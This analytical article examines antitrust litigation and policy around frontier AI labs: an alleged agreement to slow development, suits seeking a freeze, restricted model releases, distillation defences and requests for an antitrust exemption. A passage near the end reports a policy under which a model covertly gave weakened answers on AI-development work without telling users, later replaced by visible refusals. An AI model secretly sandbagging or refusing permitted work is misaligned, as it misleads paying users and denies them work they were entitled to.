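The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent every paying subscriber to those services in the country, which requires a judge to approve the class. Stan reports that they want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages.

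The subscribers argue that improvement is part of what a lab produces, so an agreement to improve more slowly restricts output. Cartels usually raise prices or sell less, but the subscribers don't accuse the labs of fixing the monthly fee or turning customers away. If competition would bring a better model every three months and an agreement stretched the gap to six, a subscriber paying $20 a month would still spend $240 a year but would get two new models instead of four.

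This claim seems less strange given that the DOJ made a similar one in 1969 about carmakers and pollution controls, and that AI customers pay for new models. Anthropic told investors that models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of its revenue in the last quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

### An agreement made in public

The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. In a passage quoted by Stan, they write that the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their account, Amodei proposed it in his essay, the other leaders accepted the same day, and Lehane confirmed it by remarking that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026)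 reports that they trace the agreement's beginnings to the July statement by lab employees, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The plaintiffs avoid the usual difficulty of proving that competitors communicated, because the labs can hardly deny what their leaders published. But the plaintiffs have to rely on those statements, which are vaguer than the terms of a typical cartel.

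The plaintiffs emphasize Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver. They say that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption, and that no agency ordered the labs to cooperate. They argue that by asking for permission, the labs showed they understood their plan as coordination between competitors. They treat Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the talks Lehane described, as proof of intent.

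Amodei's request for a waiver is weaker evidence than that argument implies. It suggests he thought joint limits on pace might be illegal without a waiver, which is a reason to wait for one. It does not show that any such limits were already in place.

Altman's statement is also more ambiguous than the plaintiffs suggest. Fortune quotes him as saying that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He may have meant safety tests and outside evaluators, not a slower pace. But a plaintiff in a civil case can win without proving intent, by proving that an agreement harmed competition.

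According to Tom's Hardware, the subscribers agree that AI development needs to slow for safety, and they do not call the labs' safety concerns fake. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the labs substitute "collective restraint for individual accountability".

This concession is partly shrewd, because the subscribers would gain little by proving that the labs exaggerated the danger. Since the *Professional Engineers* decision, competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is dangerous. But the concession also helps the defendants, because if the danger is real, four chief executives could each have noticed it and said so without agreeing on anything.

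### A shared opinion or a commitment

In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court described an antitrust conspiracy as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Competitors can make such a commitment without signing anything or settling every detail, but agreeing with a rival's essay does not amount to one.

Amodei proposed joint limits on the pace of AI progress but named no speed, starting date or penalty for breaking them. Among those who replied, only Altman made a commitment. He promised to admit outside evaluators, which a lab can do while developing models as fast as before.

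The private talks help the subscribers' case more, because competitors who meet for weeks have a chance to settle what they leave vague in public. Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners in the talks, so the case against SpaceXAI depends mostly on Musk's posts.

*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis credited to ChatGPT-5.6, reports that the plaintiffs also allege a working group had operated since July. A machine-written summary is a poor source for what a court filing contains. If the group existed, its agendas would matter more than anything the executives posted, because they would show whether the labs discussed how to test models or when to release them.

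Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October, gives some evidence on whether the proposed limits were already binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that the company would admit evaluators on its own but take the other steps only if the whole industry did. He also interprets recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, because the company warned investors that it would lose to competitors without it. A company that had already agreed with its main competitors to slow down would be unlikely to describe its plans this way.

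Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", as quoted in Yeni Şafak. This warning doesn't rule out a deal, because Anthropic may have been thinking of Meta and the Chinese developers, which would be the main source of this risk if OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had accepted the same limits. The prospectus carries some weight because companies can be sued for misleading investors, but Anthropic's lawyers presumably wrote it with the subscribers' suit in mind.

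The subscribers therefore have strong evidence that Amodei proposed an agreement, some evidence that three labs discussed safety together, and little evidence that anyone accepted a limit. That may still be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, at which a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make an agreement plausible. The customers in *Twombly* could point to a chief executive who had explained why his company stayed out of a neighbouring company's territory, whereas the subscribers can point to one who asked his competitors to act together and to an executive who confirmed that some of them were talking.

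If the judge let the case continue, the subscribers could demand the labs' internal messages and question their executives under oath about what the three labs discussed. That evidence could end the case quickly or make it much stronger.

### What petitioning immunity removes

Many of the labs' public actions were requests to the government, which petitioning immunity protects. The subscribers have tried to avoid this defence by objecting only to what the labs allegedly agreed to do while waiting for the government to act. But Amodei's essay mixes the two by presenting joint voluntary limits as a stopgap until the law caught up. A lab could argue that the whole essay was part of a campaign for legislation. The railroads in *Noerr* also addressed the public to influence the government.

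If a judge accepted that argument, the waiver request could not itself be the offence, but the subscribers could probably still present it to a jury as evidence of what the talks were for. The Supreme Court noted in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that a trial judge may admit evidence of protected petitions to show the purpose and character of other conduct, unless the evidence would be unduly prejudicial.

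The immunity might also cover the private talks. If the three labs spent their meetings drafting a speed limit to propose to Congress, and each remained free to develop models as fast as it liked, the subscribers would have no case.

### Injury within six days

Under Section 1, price-fixing competitors break the law as soon as they agree, even if they never carry out the plan. But a private plaintiff seeking damages must also prove that the harm to competition caused a loss to their business or property. In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), the Supreme Court held that consumers who pay more for a product because of an antitrust violation have suffered a loss to their property. A subscriber who pays the same price for a worse product can make a similar argument.

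The timing is the weakest part of the claim. The models on sale on 18 September came from work done months earlier, so an agreement made on 12 September could hardly have made them worse. Even if the alleged coordination began in July, its effect on a finished product by September would be hard to find. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs argue that the slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, which is a claim about future harm.

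The possible damages depend heavily on how much time has passed since the agreement. Suppose it immediately made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10 per cent less. Six days of the subscription cost about $4, so each subscriber would have lost about 40 cents in that time. For 20 million subscribers, the loss would be $8 million, or $24 million after trebling. After a year, each subscriber would have lost $24, and the trebled total would be $1.44 billion. If the agreement had no effect on any product, the damages would be zero however long the case lasted.

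The subscribers would also have to separate the effects of an agreement from those of decisions each lab made alone. If Anthropic's next model arrives six weeks late, they would need evidence of how long Anthropic would have waited without an agreement. An economist could compare release dates before and after September, but fear of another accident, which began at about the same time, would also have affected those dates.

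Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus, its most capable line on general sale at the time, by 20 per cent in September. A price cut in the month of the alleged cartel looks like competition, but it does not settle the case. The subscribers allege a loss of quality, and their monthly fees are separate from what businesses pay to run a model.

The subscribers have a better chance of an injunction, since a plaintiff can obtain one by showing a significant threat of loss rather than an actual loss. They would still need to prove that an agreement exists or is imminent. The injunction might be modest, forbidding the four labs to set joint limits on pace but leaving each free to slow down alone.

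The subscribers could also have difficulty getting a nationwide class approved. Whether the labs agreed is the same question for every subscriber, but the damage would differ between them. A programmer who works in Claude all day would notice a delayed model, while somebody who uses ChatGPT to write birthday invitations might not. The subscribers would have to show that a common method could measure the loss across the class.

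### SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case

The early dispute in court was about procedure. SpaceXAI asked to be separated from the case and tried to invoke arbitration, and on 27 October the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had denied the request for separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling keeps SpaceXAI in the case with the other three companies, but it doesn't decide whether there was an agreement.

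Arbitration would replace the judge and jury with a private arbitrator. Consumer contracts that require arbitration often forbid class claims too, in which case each subscriber would have to pursue their claim alone. Hiring an economist to study the AI industry would cost more than the $24 at stake, or even the $72 a subscriber could win if damages were tripled. The Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause that barred class claims in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), even though proving the antitrust claim would have cost each plaintiff more than they could win.

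SpaceXAI has another reason to want to leave. Each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for the whole loss the conspiracy caused, and a defendant that pays more than its share cannot make the others contribute. If the class won $300 million, the subscribers could in principle collect all of it from SpaceXAI, no matter how few of them used Grok.

In September, a California federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' case against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, Law360 reported. The dismissal is only a limited guide to *Buist*, because the Microsoft case concerned a contract between a cloud company and its customer, while *Buist* concerns competitors, whose agreements courts treat more strictly. It does show that AI subscribers who avoid arbitration may still lose if their theory of harm fails.

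### The suit to stop the labs

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued the same four labs and Meta for continuing to develop more capable models. The plaintiffs are the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

| | Subscribers' suit | Nonprofits' suit |
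|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal court, Northern District of California | San Francisco Superior Court, a state court |
| Law | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | California's unfair competition law |
| Complaint about the labs | They agreed to slow down together | They keep building systems they cannot control |
| Claimed loss | Less value for paid subscriptions | Resources diverted from other work |
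| Remedy | Treble damages and an injunction | An order freezing development |

California's unfair competition law covers a wide range of unlawful and unfair business practices, and a plaintiff doesn't have to show that competition suffered. The nonprofits argue that the labs violate the state's policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. Athrappully (2026) reported in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the nonprofits want an order barring each lab from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

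Their evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face, the labs' own warnings, and a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told regulators that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. California law bars a developer from defending itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously.

The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from planned work to address the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court held that resources an organisation diverts to counter a threat to its mission can count as such a loss. Federal courts have become less receptive to that argument, which may be one reason the nonprofits sued in state court.

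A freeze would be a drastic order for one judge to make. The labs could argue that California's legislature has already considered the dangers of frontier AI and, in SB 53, chose to require disclosure and incident reporting. California courts are reluctant to use the unfair competition law to forbid what the legislature has permitted, although SB 53 doesn't say that labs may build any model they like.

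The order would also need a measure of capability. If a new model wrote better code than the current one but made more mistakes in medicine, the court would have to decide whether it was more capable. The labs could dispute whether the order allowed a cheaper model with the same test scores.

Warnings about danger help the plaintiffs in both suits. The subscribers can use them to show why the labs might have agreed to slow down, and the nonprofits can use them to show that the labs knew the risks. But if the labs answer the subscribers by proving that they kept developing at full speed, the nonprofits can use that proof against them. The labs can avoid contradicting themselves by showing that each made its own decisions about safety.

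A lab could still satisfy both sets of plaintiffs, because neither wants competitors to regulate themselves. The subscribers object to joint restraint, and the nonprofits want a court to impose restraint. If a judge ordered all five labs to stop, the subscribers would lose the improvements they pay for but would have no antitrust claim.

A settlement would carry more antitrust risk. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the terms on which competitors settle a lawsuit can violate antitrust law. If the five labs ended the nonprofits' suit by jointly promising not to release better models for a year, the subscribers could add that promise to their complaint.

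States are also asking judges to restrain OpenAI alone. Florida sued the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued in October, seeking penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

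OpenAI replied to Florida that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". An order against OpenAI alone could send its customers to Anthropic and Google, which would remain free to release better models. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to prefer limits that bind everyone.

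## Do restricted releases and shared defences shut competitors out?

Both lawsuits concern how fast the labs develop new models, but critics also complain about who may use existing ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a powerful new model only to selected partners at first, and several labs exchanged information about developers who were copying their models. The labs gave safety reasons, but these steps also gave some companies better tools than their competitors and made it harder for others to catch up with the labs.

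### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million of free use.

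Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that the programme could violate Section 1. Its members privately exchange technical data and advice, and she notes that the DOJ has said exchanging information can be illegal even without price fixing. She also thinks a court could treat the programme as a concerted refusal to deal, in which several companies agree not to trade with another. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while its competitors cannot, and CrowdStrike has a tool that smaller security companies lack. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not on the list, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

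The harm to an outsider depends on what it sells. Several smaller browsers use Google's open-source code, so many of Google's repairs will reach them too. A small security company is worse off because it sells the search for flaws. If a larger competitor can search with Mythos, customers have a reason to switch.

### When a refusal to deal is illegal

Lawyers also call a concerted refusal to deal a group boycott. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop alleged that the department-store chain next door had persuaded manufacturers and distributors to charge it more or refuse to supply it. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott was illegal per se, even though shoppers could buy the same appliances at many other stores.

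The Court later narrowed the per se rule against group boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member. The Court would not apply the rule unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed. *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) limited the rule to agreements between direct competitors, so a company does not break it simply by choosing one trading partner over another, even for a bad reason.

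The NYNEX decision weakens Singh's boycott claim, because Anthropic appears to have chosen the members itself. A supplier choosing its own customers is not an agreement between competitors, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The claim would be stronger if members could keep their own competitors out. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the news agency's by-laws let member newspapers obstruct the admission of their local competitors, and the Court found that this violated the Sherman Act. If CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete in security software, had jointly asked Anthropic to refuse a third security company, the case would look more like *Associated Press*. Anthropic's announcements mention no such request and give members no vote on admission.

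These cases, and the conditions Singh wants regulators to examine, suggest five questions about any restriction on access.

| Question | Less suspect | More suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the outsider out? | One supplier, deciding alone | The outsider's competitors, acting together |
| Can the outsider find a substitute? | Yes, at a reasonable price | No, and it cannot compete without one |
| What is the test for entry? | The risk of misuse or the need for protection | Whether the applicant competes with members |
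| How do insiders use the access? | To repair their own systems | To improve the products they sell |
| When does the restriction end? | When the danger has passed | No date or condition |

Glasswing's entry test favours large companies. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that an attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Protecting such companies first makes sense, but a start-up trying to challenge one of them is unlikely to have software that 100 million people depend on. However, Anthropic said it intended to admit more infrastructure providers, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers.

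The limit on how members use the model is also hard to apply. Singh describes a mandate to use it only for finding and fixing flaws, and she wants regulators to check that members don't use it to improve what they sell. A bank that repairs its own payment system is clearly within that limit. But a security company that repairs its customers' systems is selling the repair, so the limit doesn't protect the company's smaller competitors.

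### Evidence for the restriction

Singh is sceptical of the danger partly because OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and the large-scale harm never happened. Some critics regard the secrecy around Mythos as marketing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, provides evidence that does not rely on Anthropic's claims. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025.

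The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the simulation in six of ten attempts and also completed a second one that the first version had failed to finish.

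Anthropic was therefore not alone in describing Mythos as dangerous. It is less clear that the model was far ahead of its competitors. Chris Meserole, who directs the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that Mythos's results continued a long trend, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved one of the institute's simulations (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If customers can get similar abilities elsewhere, Anthropic's restriction protects the public less, but it also gives Glasswing's members less of an advantage.

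The strongest argument for a staged release is that fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If everyone had received the model at once, attackers could have found the same flaws before defenders had fixed them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent software developer Simon Willison accepted that the industry needed time to prepare.

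Access has since partly widened. On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the safeguards to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as a new restricted version, Mythos 5. Fable has classifiers, programs that detect requests on particular subjects, and passes requests about hacking to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company put broad coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. In September Anthropic again released a restricted version, Mythos 5.1, and a general one, Fable 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026). A small security company can now buy access to the same underlying model as CrowdStrike, but without the hacking abilities it most needs.

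### Distillation and the labs' shared data

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model thousands of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. It may also ask the stronger model to explain its reasoning step by step, which is also useful training material. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the technique is common and often legitimate. Google uses it to make small, cheap versions of its Gemini models, and academics use it in research. Toner adds that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It mainly supplies training data, and the developer still has to do the rest of the work.

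The labs call distillation "adversarial" when a competitor does it against their terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

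This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Mahmood (2026) testified that a US House committee had already found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models this way. Toner considers the evidence of copying strong but doubts that copying is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She says public information does not show how much it helps them.

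The labs have two reasons to stop other developers from training on their models' answers. A model trained on Claude's answers may learn some of its abilities without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. If the developer then publishes the trained parameters, anybody can use those abilities without supervision. The copy also competes with Claude, probably at a lower price. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens and the developer paid $25 per million tokens, the whole campaign would cost $800,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

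The copier pays for those tokens, so the lab loses money only later, when customers choose the cheaper model. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that US authorities estimate such copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year. Some of that lost revenue is money customers saved. Meserole testified that distillation has helped cut the American lead from 12 to 18 months down to four to six months, Just Security reported. A longer lead would give governments and defenders more time to prepare, and would also let the labs charge more for their newest models.

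One Chinese model raises a doubt about the security argument for restricting releases. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. But the Commerce Department's AI centre helped test K3's hacking skills and found them well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. One possible reason is that Fable passes hacking requests to an older model, so Moonshot could not have copied those skills from it. If so, restricting one dangerous ability may protect the public while still letting cheaper competitors learn everything else.

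#### Warning each other or acting together

Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other labs. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were exchanging such information through the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole was more cautious in June, saying that antitrust law had made the members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". These accounts are compatible if the labs exchange signs of copying but each chooses its own response. However, Meserole represents companies that would benefit from looser rules, and the Just Security article that quotes him was written by people who had drafted a legislative proposal to allow more cooperation.

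*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) suggests that AI labs may lawfully share signs that someone is copying their models. Cement makers promised builders a fixed price for the cement a particular job needed. Some builders ordered cement for the same job from several makers and, if the price rose, took more than the job required. The makers pooled information about these contracts to catch them. They also exchanged lists of customers who paid late. The Supreme Court allowed both practices because the makers were protecting themselves from fraud and each still decided for itself whom to supply on credit.

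A joint punishment would be riskier. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs, arguing that they were defending themselves against wrongful copying. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been even if copying had broken the law in every state. For the AI labs, the closest equivalent would be an agreement not to supply any cloud company that hosted a distilled model. Since 1985 courts have been less ready to treat boycotts as illegal per se, but stopping copyists would still be a poor defence.

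Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI and Google that 500 accounts paid with the same card and sent almost identical prompts. The labs are acting roughly like the cement makers if each checks its own records and makes its own decision, and more like the dress designers if they agree to ban any account that one of them reports. Automatic bans would also make mistakes worse. Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to catch legitimate users too. If each of three labs wrongly flagged 1 per cent of university researchers, and their mistakes were independent, about 3 per cent of researchers would lose access to all three (1 − 0.99³). If the labs acted separately, nearly all of those researchers could still use the other two.

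What labs share also matters. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests sharing data about accounts, network origins and patterns of behaviour, along with coded versions of prompts that let a lab recognise a prompt without reading it. The coded prompts reveal little about a lab's business, but a long list of accounts could reveal who its customers are.

Some policy researchers are considering a stronger measure, in which each lab would first release a new model only to trusted partners, so that Chinese developers could not copy it immediately. But a copier needs access to only one good model, so this would work only if all the leading labs did it. Just Security acknowledges that such coordination could resemble a restriction on output and might be illegal per se. Ordinary customers and American start-ups, who far outnumber the copiers, would also have to wait.

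### Limits a lab sets by itself

OpenAI has also limited who can use its models. Just Security reported that the company first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is meant to help trusted security specialists find and repair flaws more quickly. Meserole described it to Congress alongside Glasswing.

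OpenAI's restrictions resemble Anthropic's, but similar conduct isn't an agreement, and neither lab seems to have needed one to restrict access. The government's request explains the limited release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI announced its security programme in February 2026, two months before Glasswing began. Each lab also had its own reason to be cautious, since a lab whose model enabled a major attack could expect lawsuits and regulation.

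When a lab acts alone, the relevant law is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company to monopolise a market or try to. It rarely requires a company to deal with its competitors. In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski areas in a Colorado resort ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that competitor tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, partly because it had given up profitable sales to weaken a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described that decision as close to the outer limit of liability under Section 2.

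A plaintiff would also have to show that the lab had monopoly power or was dangerously close to gaining it. Courts rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half the market, and no lab had half in either Menlo Ventures' estimate or OpenRouter's data.

#### Anthropic's June policy

Anthropic's most disputed restriction applied to people building AI models. In its original system card for Fable 5, published on 9 June, Anthropic said the model would be less effective at helping with frontier AI development, such as work on training systems for large models or AI chip design, and that users would not be told when this happened. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic might alter the prompt or use steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal calculations. A researcher could therefore have paid for a deliberately weakened answer and thought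 it was the best Fable could do.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's stated reason for the policy, which was that helping other developers build powerful systems could speed up AI without ensuring that they had adequate safeguards. Anthropic added that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service. Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball did not say that the argument was correct, but his remark carried weight because it went beyond accusing Anthropic of a mistake.

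Anthropic apologised the next day and announced that it would make the restriction visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it said it had hidden the safeguards because hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner, whereas visible ones take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". According to the 11 June revision of its system card, Fable now passes the flagged requests to an Opus model and, in Anthropic's apps, tells the user which one. Customers whose own software sends requests to Fable instead receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

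The change ended the deception but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but said Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic estimated that the original restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. This is reassuring for ordinary customers, but it is a poor measure of the effect on competition, because few people train frontier models and many of those who do work for Anthropic's competitors.

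A lawsuit over the revised policy would still be difficult. Anthropic made the decision alone, its market share is probably too small, and a competitor can still use Opus 4.8 or buy from another lab. Unlike the ski company, Anthropic did not withdraw something it had long sold to a competitor.

Anthropic's safety reason for limiting AI development is weaker than its reason for limiting hacking. The limit on hacking applies to anyone Anthropic has not vetted, whether or not they compete with it. The limit on AI development applies to the work of building a competing model, while Anthropic continues to use its best models for its own research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the frontier would advance faster and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic could answer that it trusts its own safeguards more than those of other developers, but the classifiers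 respond to the subject of a request, so they would also block a competitor with equally good safeguards.

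## Do the labs need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety?

The labs already exchange warnings and have tested each other's released models, so existing antitrust law leaves them some room to cooperate. People who want the rules changed argue that the labs would do much more if they were less afraid of lawsuits. Critics answer that honest safety work is already legal, and that an exemption would mainly protect an agreement to slow down.

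### The argument from uncertainty

The case for new rules starts from Felstead's worry that labs will avoid even cooperation they could defend in court. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, calls this overdeterrence in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. Abbott points out that a company weighs its own gain from a joint project against its legal risk, even though much of the benefit may go to others.

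Suppose two labs consider testing each other's unreleased models for dangerous skills. The tests would be worth $50 million to the public and $2 million to each lab. If each lab sees a 5 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $60 million, its expected loss is $3 million and it refuses. If an official assurance cut that chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $600,000 and the tests would go ahead without an exemption.

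The agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their 2000 guidelines, which they said relied on outdated policy statements. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, so his later opposition to an exemption does not come from hostility to guidance. The agencies' inquiry into a replacement closed to comments on 24 April 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they were still working on an update in July, and no new guidelines had appeared by early December.

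The old guidelines would not have reassured labs that wanted to slow down together, because the guidelines treated agreements that almost always reduce output as illegal per se. Their loss matters more for joint testing and research, where companies could once consult them to see how the agencies would reason.

The labs disagree about what they need. Anthropic, quoted by Felstead, has said that clearer rules would help to settle "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Amodei's request for a waiver goes further, as does the broader request that Law360 reported. OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for a waiver.

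### Has antitrust law stopped any safety work?

No lab has publicly named a safety project that it dropped because of antitrust law. Felstead suspects that antitrust concerns kept unreleased models out of the 2025 joint tests, but this is a guess, and commercial secrecy explains the omission just as well. Few companies would show a competitor their next product even if the law clearly allowed it.

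Meserole's testimony that the Frontier Model Forum's members were wary of discussing distillation is better evidence. But distillation also threatens the labs commercially, so his example is about cooperating to protect their business as much as to protect the public.

We shouldn't expect much direct evidence, because companies don't announce the meetings they decide not to hold. Abbott makes a similar point about innovation, that we can't see the products and standards companies never develop. The labs could still support their claim better, for example by describing a plan their lawyers rejected.

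The labs could also ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. No lab has publicly said that it requested one for a safety project. This is only a weak point against the labs, because Felstead calls the procedure onerous and a favourable letter would not stop customers from suing.

### The enforcers' answers

Ferguson responded on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. According to Mondaq, he told an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules and an exemption at the same time.

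The two requests overlap. If Congress set a speed limit for AI development, each lab would obey it, and the labs would not need permission to agree on one. Amodei says Congress is slow and the labs need something in the meantime. An exemption that expired when a law took effect would fit that explanation and answer part of Ferguson's objection, while a permanent exemption would be more consistent with Ferguson's suspicion.

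Woodward, at the DOJ, was more welcoming. He thought the existing framework could accommodate coordination on safety, but said that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The DOJ was also reportedly considering new guidance. His assurance may not last, because he is running the Antitrust Division only until it has a permanent head. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the post in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Woodward also helps lead the DOJ's Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates enforcement on AI, so he might later investigate a lab that came to him for advice.

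Two Biden administration officials also rejected an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, wrote that existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Both may be right about the law, but their agencies withdrew the guidelines explaining it while they were in charge.

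Kanter's answer covers joint testing and warnings about threats. He added that the companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. None of the four officials said that competitors may agree to slow down. The officials are telling the labs that they need no exemption for work they mostly do already, but the companies that approached Congress wanted one for a coordinated slowdown.

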